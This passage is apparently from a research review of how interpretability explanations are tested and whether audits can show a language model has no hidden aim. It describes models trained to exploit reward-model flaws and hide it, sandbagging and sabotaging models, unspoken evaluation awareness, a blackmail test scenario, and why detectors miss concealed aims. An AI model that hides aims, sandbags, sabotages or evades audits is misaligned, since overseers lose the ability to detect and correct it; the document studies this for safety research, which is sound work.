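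| Dimension | What it asks | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts ranked as important really have large effects? | Correlation between the importance scores and the effects of changing each part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of inputs on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the result survive a new random seed, new settings or a rewording? | Overlap between the features found in separate runs |
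| Causal validity | Does the behaviour depend on these parts, and on these alone? | Ablating the parts, then ablating everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour when they have it |

Causal validity has the most exact definitions. Two of them are

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit ablated) / (score of the intact network)

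sufficiency = (score with everything except the circuit ablated) / (score of the intact network)

Suppose a network scores 0.90 on some task. When researchers ablate a circuit, the score falls to 0.09, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 0.09/0.90 = 0.9. When they ablate everything except the circuit, the network scores 0.81, so the circuit's sufficiency is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9.

These ratios can be misleading because they are based on a score of zero meaning a complete loss of the ability. On a task with two possible answers, a network that only guesses scores about 0.50. A circuit responsible for the whole ability would then get a necessity of only 1 − 0.50/0.90, or about 0.44, and a useless circuit would get a sufficiency of 0.56. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both tests on random sets of parts of the same size, to see what a meaningless circuit would score.

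A circuit's specificity can be defined as its effect on the task divided by its total effect on that task and a set of control tasks. If ablating the circuit lowers the score by 0.81 on both the task and a single unrelated control task, its specificity is 0.5. A low value suggests that the ablation damaged the network generally, so the circuit may have no special connection with the task.

### When a backup takes over

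A real mechanism can look unnecessary if the network has a second way to do the job. Suppose path A normally produces the answer, but path B takes over when A fails:

| Paths ablated | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.88 |
| B | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.09 |

The necessity of A is 1 − 0.88/0.90, or about 0.02, so a researcher who ablated only A would conclude that it hardly matters. Ablating both paths gives a necessity of 0.9.

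Real networks do something similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The paper also describes an experiment that revealed a backup in the brains of mice. Each half of a mouse's brain has an area that prepares the next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one of these areas, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse had to move. The comparison showed that either half could hold the plan and restore it in the other.

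Interventions can also make a part look more important than it is. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon sing again. The sudden loss disrupts circuits downstream. Ablating part of a network may likewise disrupt the rest by giving it activations unlike any it received in training.

*Evaluating Explanations* describes a stricter test that can reveal a missing backup. Researchers remove the same parts, K, from the proposed circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare the scores:

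|score(C without K) − score(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every choice of K. If the proposed circuit contains only path A, removing A from the circuit leaves nothing and gives a score of 0.09, while the whole model without A still scores 0.88. The gap of 0.79 shows that the circuit is missing something. But a circuit with 20 parts has more than a million possible choices of K, so researchers can only check most circuits approximately.

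### Swapping activations between inputs

Even a careful ablation shows only that a part of the network matters, not what it does. To test an explanation of its role, researchers can replace the part's activations with those from another input and check whether the result matches the explanation's prediction.

Causal scrubbing tests whether a part of a network carries only the information that an explanation says it does. Suppose the explanation is that a neuron records only whether a text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Researchers can replace the neuron's value on that text with its value on any other text that opened with the same mark. If the network's behaviour changes, the neuron must also carry other information that affects the behaviour.

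Causal abstraction tests whether a whole algorithm describes what a network computes. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match each of its variables to a separate group of neurons, and check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching neurons. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone thinks it adds the first two and holds the subtotal in a certain group of neurons. Researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but give that group the activations it had for 4, 5 and 7. If the group holds the subtotal, which is now 9, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the group instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, which is now 12, the network should output 1 + 12 = 13.

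The algorithm's score is the share of such swaps for which it gives the same answer as the network. This is a much harder test than matching outputs, because both algorithms in the example add correctly but only one predicts the result of the swap. Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the network uses that algorithm.

### More than one explanation can fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that this assumption is false. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

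The network was small enough for the team to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations. The team also tested two candidate algorithms by causal abstraction, and each got a perfect score in more than one place in the network.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few tests that could expose a wrong explanation. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more groups of neurons that might happen to match a wrong algorithm. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One could accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. That is reasonable for XOR, where anyone can check all four inputs. With a language model, two explanations could make the same predictions for every input that researchers tried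 but different predictions for one that they didn't, and then a deployer would need to know which was right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network's internal structure provides one ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. The XOR result shows that current tests may be unable to identify that explanation, though it doesn't refute their view.

An explanation can also seem to fit a network that has learned nothing. For example, sparse autoencoders can produce plausible features from a network with random weights. This is probably partly because even a random network's activations depend on the words it is given, so some pattern in them will respond to texts about dogs. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Barez and colleagues say that many papers still omit comparisons with simple alternatives, and they suggest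 random directions as one baseline.

If features are real parts of a network, a second autoencoder trained from a different random start should find them again. To check, researchers pair each feature from one autoencoder with a similar one from the other and measure how closely the pairs match. Hu and colleagues report that individual features can change from one training run to the next while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. A subspace contains every pattern made by mixing a given set of directions, and different sets of directions can produce the same subspace.

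This matters for safety claims that rest on one feature. An auditor might report that a model's "deception" feature stayed inactive, but a second autoencoder might not contain that feature. A claim about the subspace would be more likely to hold up. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit (neuron, feature or circuit) as another hypothesis to test.

### Two explanations of a network that combines shuffles

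Researchers have disagreed in this way about a network trained on a purely mathematical task. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a mathematical group, so doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output that single shuffle, so it has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the network that adds on a circle combines angles. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it works with cosets, which are equal-sized classes of shuffles, such as the 24 that move the top card to third place. The two mechanisms are incompatible, though both accounts seemed valid.

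*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure that both Chughtai's team and Stander's team had overlooked. It is easiest to picture with four cards, one at each corner of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces). Every shuffle of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. The network learns a set of directions that behave like the corners, and the matrices that Chughtai's team noticed move these corners around. A neuron's response depends on where one corner goes, so it is the same for all shuffles that send that corner to the same place, which fits what Stander's team saw.

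For input shuffles x and y, one of these circuits gives a possible answer z the score

−Σ (b · Mb′) × max(0, a · (b − b′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners b and b′, a is a fixed direction, and M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ (x⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes x). If z is the right answer, everything cancels and M leaves each corner where it is. The first factor is then largest when b and b′ are the same corner, but in that case the second factor is zero, so the right answer avoids the biggest deductions. A wrong answer moves some corners, and large values then fall on pairs that do count.

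The team graded the explanation by converting it into a proof of the network's accuracy, following Gross and colleagues. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network and calculates how far that network scores the right answer above the others. It then bounds how much the real network can differ from the idealised one. Where the gap in scores is larger than any possible difference, the real network must also give the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it may then be weak.

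For networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the new explanation led to a proof that was three times faster than trying every input. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that those explanations were incomplete, though a better proof based on them might be possible. The new explanation may also be incomplete, since more than half the networks didn't reach the 95% guarantee.

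### Testing the Jacobian lens

No such proof is available for a large language model, so explanations of it have to be supported by experiments. A recent example that received unusually thorough outside review is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

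An older tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of a network and reads it as if it came from the last layer. This often gives nonsense, because the middle layers may represent things differently. The Jacobian lens translates the activation first. Leaving out a rescaling step, its formula is

word scores = W(Jh).

Here h is the activation and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word. The matrix J describes how a small change in h changes the final activations, averaged over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates the model's general disposition to output certain words from the effects of one particular context. The logit lens is the same formula without J.

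The Anthropic team thinks that the lens picks out a small set of representations that the model uses for reporting and reasoning, while routine processing happens elsewhere. This predicts which behaviours an intervention should change and which it should not. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and the team swapped the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

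Anthropic published reviews by invited experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of human consciousness behind Anthropic's hypothesis, asked for evidence that verbalizable representations switch on completely or not at all, as the theory says conscious contents do in the brain. Anthropic then added an analysis of ambiguous inputs, in which the early layers represented the ambiguity but the later ones quickly settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache considered the question still open and noted that the model mostly lacks the feedback loops that sustain such activity in a brain.

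Neel Nanda looked for simpler explanations of the results. When a model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", replacing "France" with another country inside the model changes the capital it names. This suggests that the model first works out the country. But the same change might occur without that step if the directions for France and Paris share a general "Frenchness", so that changing one partly changes the other. In that case, replacing "Paris" directly should work about as well as replacing "France". In the relevant layers of Claude, replacing the country worked significantly better, which is evidence against this simpler explanation.

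Nanda and two students then tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They replicated the tests with words in several languages and with typing errors, and found a weak effect on what the model reported. They could not replicate the tests with poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because the model was weaker or they had made mistakes. On questions like the one about champagne, replacing the answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step, the opposite of the result on Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, this evidence against the simpler explanation comes only from Anthropic's own models.

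Nanda was also less convinced by an experiment on evaluation awareness. The lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being tested, and when those representations were removed, the model behaved maliciously, which it had not done otherwise. But removing them may also stop the model from writing such words, and what a model writes affects what it does next. Nanda concludes that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, and expects many false positives.

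Later results support this caution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the lens to a model with planted evaluation awareness that it did not put into words. The paper scored the lens by AUROC, the same measure Google DeepMind's team used for its probes, on which guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's way of reading the lens had a median score of 0.531 across four sets of prompts. Looking for a longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, but individual scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.821. How well the lens works thus depends heavily on which words the investigator looks for, and an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding won't know which to choose.

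*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) made a smaller comparison, using both lenses to look for prompts on which a model suppressed something it knew. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts, and the logit lens found 21 of those and no others. The paper calls this "absolute dominance", but if the two lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same lens by chance one time in eight.

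### Choosing between explanations that fit

When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers need other reasons to prefer one. *Evaluating Explanations*, also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, takes such reasons from the philosophy of science and applies them to neural networks. An explanation must at least be about the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. Among explanations that meet these conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness, and being hard to vary.

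A fruitful explanation predicts things that nobody knew when it was proposed. For example, the averaging explanation of the bracket circuit let Gao and colleagues predict the network's mistakes on long nested lists.

The last criterion comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if its supporters can patch it whenever it fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

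log(probability it gives to the observed data) − complexity.

Suppose someone had claimed that the bracket circuit counts open brackets. When it failed, they could add "except in long lists", an exception the averaging explanation doesn't need. An exception that takes 10 bits to write down is worth adding only if it makes the observations more than 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as probable. One that covers only one or two failures is unlikely to do that.

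Current methods meet these standards unevenly. Explanations from sparse autoencoders can be easy to vary, because researchers can always enlarge the dictionary to capture more of the activations, and some of the features barely affect the model's output. Studies of circuits usually explain one task at a time and seldom connect it to other tasks or to a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest, because these reward both accuracy and simplicity. Their rating is not neutral, since Jaburi helped develop such proofs for the networks that combine shuffles. Nobody yet knows how to make the proofs work for much larger networks.

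Simplicity is hard to define. It could mean the number of parts an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and these measures may rank the same explanations differently. Barez and colleagues have a similar problem with their five dimensions, because there is no principled way to decide what score is high enough.

### What would settle the question

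For a small network, surprise accounting or a compact proof can already show that an explanation is incomplete. For a large one, researchers would need rival explanations that predict different results, and an experiment chosen in advance to decide between them. The comparison of "France" with "Paris" was such an experiment for a single step of reasoning. A steering benchmark such as *AxBench* would not be enough, because steering along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model never uses the direction that way itself.

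Researchers also need to know how often a method gives wrong answers. They can measure this by testing it on networks whose mechanisms they built or planted, and on control networks where there is nothing to find. The experiment on unspoken evaluation awareness was such a test, and the lens did little better than chance when read the way Anthropic reads it. A planted trait may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally, so these error rates are only a rough guide. But without any error rate, a deployer cannot tell how likely an explanation of a large model is to be wrong.

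## Whether partial understanding can show that a danger is absent

An auditor who finds a mechanism for deceiving users has shown that a model is dangerous, even if the rest of the model is unexplained. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. The mechanism might be in a part of the model that nobody has explained, or in a feature that the auditor's tools have mislabelled, or it might have been inactive on every input the auditor tried. Even a good circuit leaves some of a model's behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

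### What a clean audit is worth

A clean result still counts for something. How much depends on how often the audit would catch a hidden aim if there were one. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 models have a hidden aim, so the chance before the audit is 10%, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 75% of hidden aims, 25 of those 100 models pass, along with all 900 honest ones. The chance that a model has a hidden aim after passing is therefore 25/925, or 2.7%. If the audit catches only 25% of hidden aims, the chance is 75/975, or 7.7%, which is not much better than before. In general,

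chance after a clean audit = pm / (pm + 1 − p),

where p is the chance before the audit and m is the share of hidden aims that the audit misses.

False alarms make both results less informative. If the audit that catches 75% of hidden aims also flags half of the honest models, a clean result leaves a 5.3% chance of a hidden aim, and an alarm raises the chance only to 14%. False alarm rates this high are a realistic worry. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at UK AISI over models that deliberately underperform on tests. One team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities, and gave the three honest ones distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which had not seen the training, at first flagged all three honest models and only one of the two underperforming ones.

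Auditors have done better against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to conceal the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because evidence from single conversations got lost among about 2,100 transcripts.

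Neither contest gives a detection rate that a deployer could put into the formula. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate one. A deeper problem is that researchers can measure detection rates only for aims they planted themselves, because they cannot tell that an audit missed an aim unless they know it was there.

### The aim that four teams looked for

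The best-known planted aim comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. The model in that game, which Lindsey and colleagues later studied too, exploits flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the aim was planted. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was first trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer. Some were harmless, such as recipes that include chocolate, but others could do harm, such as answers that avoid recommending a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

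Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it revealed more.

The experiment left open how much the interpretability tools had contributed. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only if it had been trained on data that included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the autoencoder may have been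 a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be of little use if a model acquired an aim that no document describes.

### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder to reveal such an aim more directly. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce the squared distance

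‖h − ĥ‖².

If a description of an activation h leaves out something important, h should be harder to reconstruct from it. Nobody knows what an activation means, but the verbalizer doesn't need to be given that information.

At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, so the team starts by training both models on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text. This recovers 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Training on the distance raises this to between 60 and 80%.

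This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also checked whether a description corresponded to something the model used. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally ends with "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with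 "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the description, though the other attempts failed and some of the new endings made little sense.

In the auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Agents with the new tool and no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool helped, but the detection rate was still low. If an audit caught 15% of hidden aims, and a model had a 10% chance of having one before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance only to 8.6%.

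Even the 15% benefited from earlier work, because the team read activations just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a relevant feature. When the team trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The tool also did not help when agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, because a simple search for "reward model" found the fictional paper almost immediately.

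### Suspicions that a model does not state

Researchers can also use the same tool to look for unstated evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, no response stated any suspicion. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

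Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that ought to affect that belief. The tool's measure rose when the team steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance. These results are fairly good evidence that the tool detects something related to evaluation awareness.

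When the tool finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The tool reported awareness less often than the model did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But it also missed the awareness on tokens right next to the written suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

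### Descriptions that are false

The descriptions also contain false statements. According to one, a text included the words "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Another, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. False statements are usually related to the real subject, so broad themes are more reliable than details. A statement is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement tends to make the activation harder to rebuild than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any single statement is true.

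All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. An auditor needs claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked that way. More training didn't make the tool noticeably more truthful about the text.

Omissions are a greater problem for showing that a danger is absent. The verbalizer can leave out anything that contributes little to rebuilding the activation, and it might be unable to express some information in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to state the trigger for a planted backdoor, even when other methods can detect it. Coverage is also limited because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. The team considers it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer.

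An activation oracle is a related tool that answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. Asking specific questions is convenient, but a question can suggest an answer. Slight rewording changed scores by up to 10% for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which oracles trained on the activations of a model with a secret developed a blind spot for that secret, although one might expect the training to make them better at finding it. An auditor who relied on such an oracle could wrongly conclude that the model had no secret.

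### Tools that gave no advantage

Three of the researchers behind the natural language autoencoder also worked on *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study in which it did not help. To test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, the team collected odd responses from ordinary models and had an AI agent investigate each one by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses.

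In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B made an error about a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 responses, it answered that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The error came from the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses.

The researchers turned such experiments into questions with known answers. A second AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times per question.

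None of the tools helped. On nearly 1,300 questions about Gemma, adding a tool changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings the team tried, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

The tools' output often described both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included the causal link for only 0.6% of the questions where the edit changed the behaviour. The predictor had to guess the link from hints that were usually in the conversation anyway.

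Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the natural language autoencoder had been needed for its published successes. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions had led Anthropic to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen's team described this behaviour and three others to older Claude models, without showing them any activations. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the right cause among their first three guesses. This weakens the case for using the tool mainly to come up with ideas, though it could still help someone find out which guess is right.

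### Why planted aims may be easier to find

The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the auditing game, an agent looked for an aim that training had added to the model. That aim can show up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, such as reward models in a conversation about omelettes, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, such as the name "max", so its presence in the activations isn't suspicious, and a predictor needs to know what the model does with it.

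Neither study tested for a hidden aim that nobody planted, which is the case that matters most to a deployer. Such an aim might stand out as the planted one did, or it might be as hard to spot as the causes of ordinary mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviours that a simple edit could switch on or off. They let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. They see their result mainly as a bad sign for harder cases, where no such experiment is available.

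Detection rates vary greatly even among planted aims. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another AI system to write many different openings of text for the model to continue, and did not look inside the model.

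Interpretability tools helped mainly with one kind of model. The researchers had planted some behaviours with documents that described them and others with conversations that demonstrated them, then trained every model not to confess. For models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models whose training also penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered it by more than three percentage points. The agents sometimes followed false leads, or saw the right features but failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but agents asked generic questions about puzzles.

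These models might differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, which would also affect how easy they are to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to remove this difference. They used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until the models showed each quirk about equally often. How easily four interpretability tools found a quirk still depended heavily on the training method used to plant it.

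The more realistic training methods often produced models that were harder to read. One of these methods mixed the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. In another experiment, the team trained a clean model on text from a model that already had the quirk, and the resulting model was usually far harder to read. All the models had only about a billion weights, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. Still, the study gives good reason to suspect that many published detection rates are too optimistic.

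### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) rejects the common view that interpretability is the only dependable way to find a deceptive AI. The argument for that view, which Nanda used to accept, is that a capable deceiver can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda still agrees with the argument about the weaknesses of behavioural tests, but says its supporters don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

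Nanda's main objection is that the absence of deception is very hard to prove. Interpretability tools leave errors, and researchers may misread the features they find. Even researchers who understood 99% of a model would need a reason to think that the deception wasn't in the other 1%. A clever enough system might also learn to arrange its computation so that researchers couldn't read it with existing tools. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but says that failing to find misalignment is little evidence that there is none. For AI far more capable than people, Nanda doesn't expect interpretability or behavioural testing to become highly reliable without a breakthrough. High reliability here means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda also admits to not knowing what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

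Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including probes, chain-of-thought monitoring and attempts to trick a model into revealing itself. This works if the methods fail in different cases. Suppose two audits each catch 75% of hidden aims and their failures are independent. Together they miss one aim in 16. One clean result lowers a 10% chance of a hidden aim to 2.7%, and a second lowers it to 0.7%. If both audits miss the same aims, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 2.7%.

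One reader objected that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. They would then not need to show that the danger is absent. Another reader replied that explanations so far capture perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts they address. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried something similar with a small language model, its predictions became much worse. Nanda added that a part that seems understood could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact strength of a feature, and that many understandable parts might combine in unexpected ways.

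Another reader thought that overseers would need to know only whether deception is rising or falling, because a nearly aligned model will either help its developers align its successors or deceive them more and more. Tracking that trend would be easier than finding every instance of deception, but only if the tool's detection rate stayed constant. If models were getting better at hiding deception, the measured level could fall while the real level rose.

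A third objection was that companies train a model's outputs heavily to seem friendly but put much less pressure on its internal computation. A real product's outputs may therefore be less honest than those of models in experiments, which would make internal evidence relatively more valuable. Nanda agreed in principle. This objection supports using interpretability, but it doesn't show that interpretability would catch nearly everything.

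One reader also cited probes that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. Nanda thought such accuracy might be possible on familiar kinds of text from a well-studied model, but said he would be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

### Measuring what audits miss

An audit with no false alarms would have to catch about 99.1% of hidden aims to lower the chance of one from 10% to 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing this catch rate with 95% confidence would require the audit to find every one of about 330 independently planted aims. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours, and the best tool found them 58% of the time.

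A larger benchmark would help only if it also covered the ways real aims might arise. The results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that it should include many training methods, including some that nobody had used to develop the tools. It should also contain honest models with odd habits, since every model in *AuditBench* has something to find and so none can test whether auditors raise false alarms about innocent models. Some models should be trained to resist the audit.

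Auditors who find every planted aim might still miss aims that arise naturally in training. Researchers could make the test more realistic by training models with flawed rewards and not choosing which aims they develop. A separate group could use the full training records to work out what each model had learned, while auditors investigated without that information. Whenever a released model turned out to have a serious fault, developers could also record whether its earlier audit had missed it. Over many models, this would give a detection rate for natural faults, though only for those that were eventually discovered.

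The alternative is to avoid searching. The proofs by Gross and colleagues put an upper bound on how often a tiny network makes mistakes, including mistakes whose cause nobody has found. A mechanistic estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would do something similar for a large model, though it would not guarantee the result. Until one of these methods works on a language model, a claim that the model has no hidden aim can be only as strong as the detection rate of the search that supports it.

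## Whether an explanation survives new inputs, further training and larger models

Researchers test an explanation on one version of a network, using inputs they chose. After release, users send prompts the researchers didn't test, the developer keeps training the model, and a larger one soon replaces it. An explanation that was correct when tested may no longer hold.

### New inputs

Steering experiments gave an early warning. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) used 40 sets of questions, in which each question had one answer that showed some trait and one that didn't. The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from each set, steered the model with it at several strengths, and measured how the model's preference between the answers changed.

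For several sets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. An average can hide this. If a direction moves 55% of answers 3 points towards a trait and the other 45% 2 points away, the average is a gain of 0.75 points. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the team had balanced the labels.

Tan's team kept the tasks the same and changed the instructions in the prompt, though Barez and colleagues cite this study as evidence that steering directions often get worse on related tasks. Directions that worked before the change usually worked after it, but they carried over less well when the new instructions had already changed the model's behaviour. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*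 (2026) found that steering was more reliable when the activations for opposite behaviours were clearly separated. Developers can measure this separation in advance as a partial check.

Google has tested probes under conditions closer to real use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid attacks in long stretches of computer code, up to about a million tokens, and had a language model disguise others as stories. Except where noted, the probes in this table trained only on short texts:

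| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the text | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
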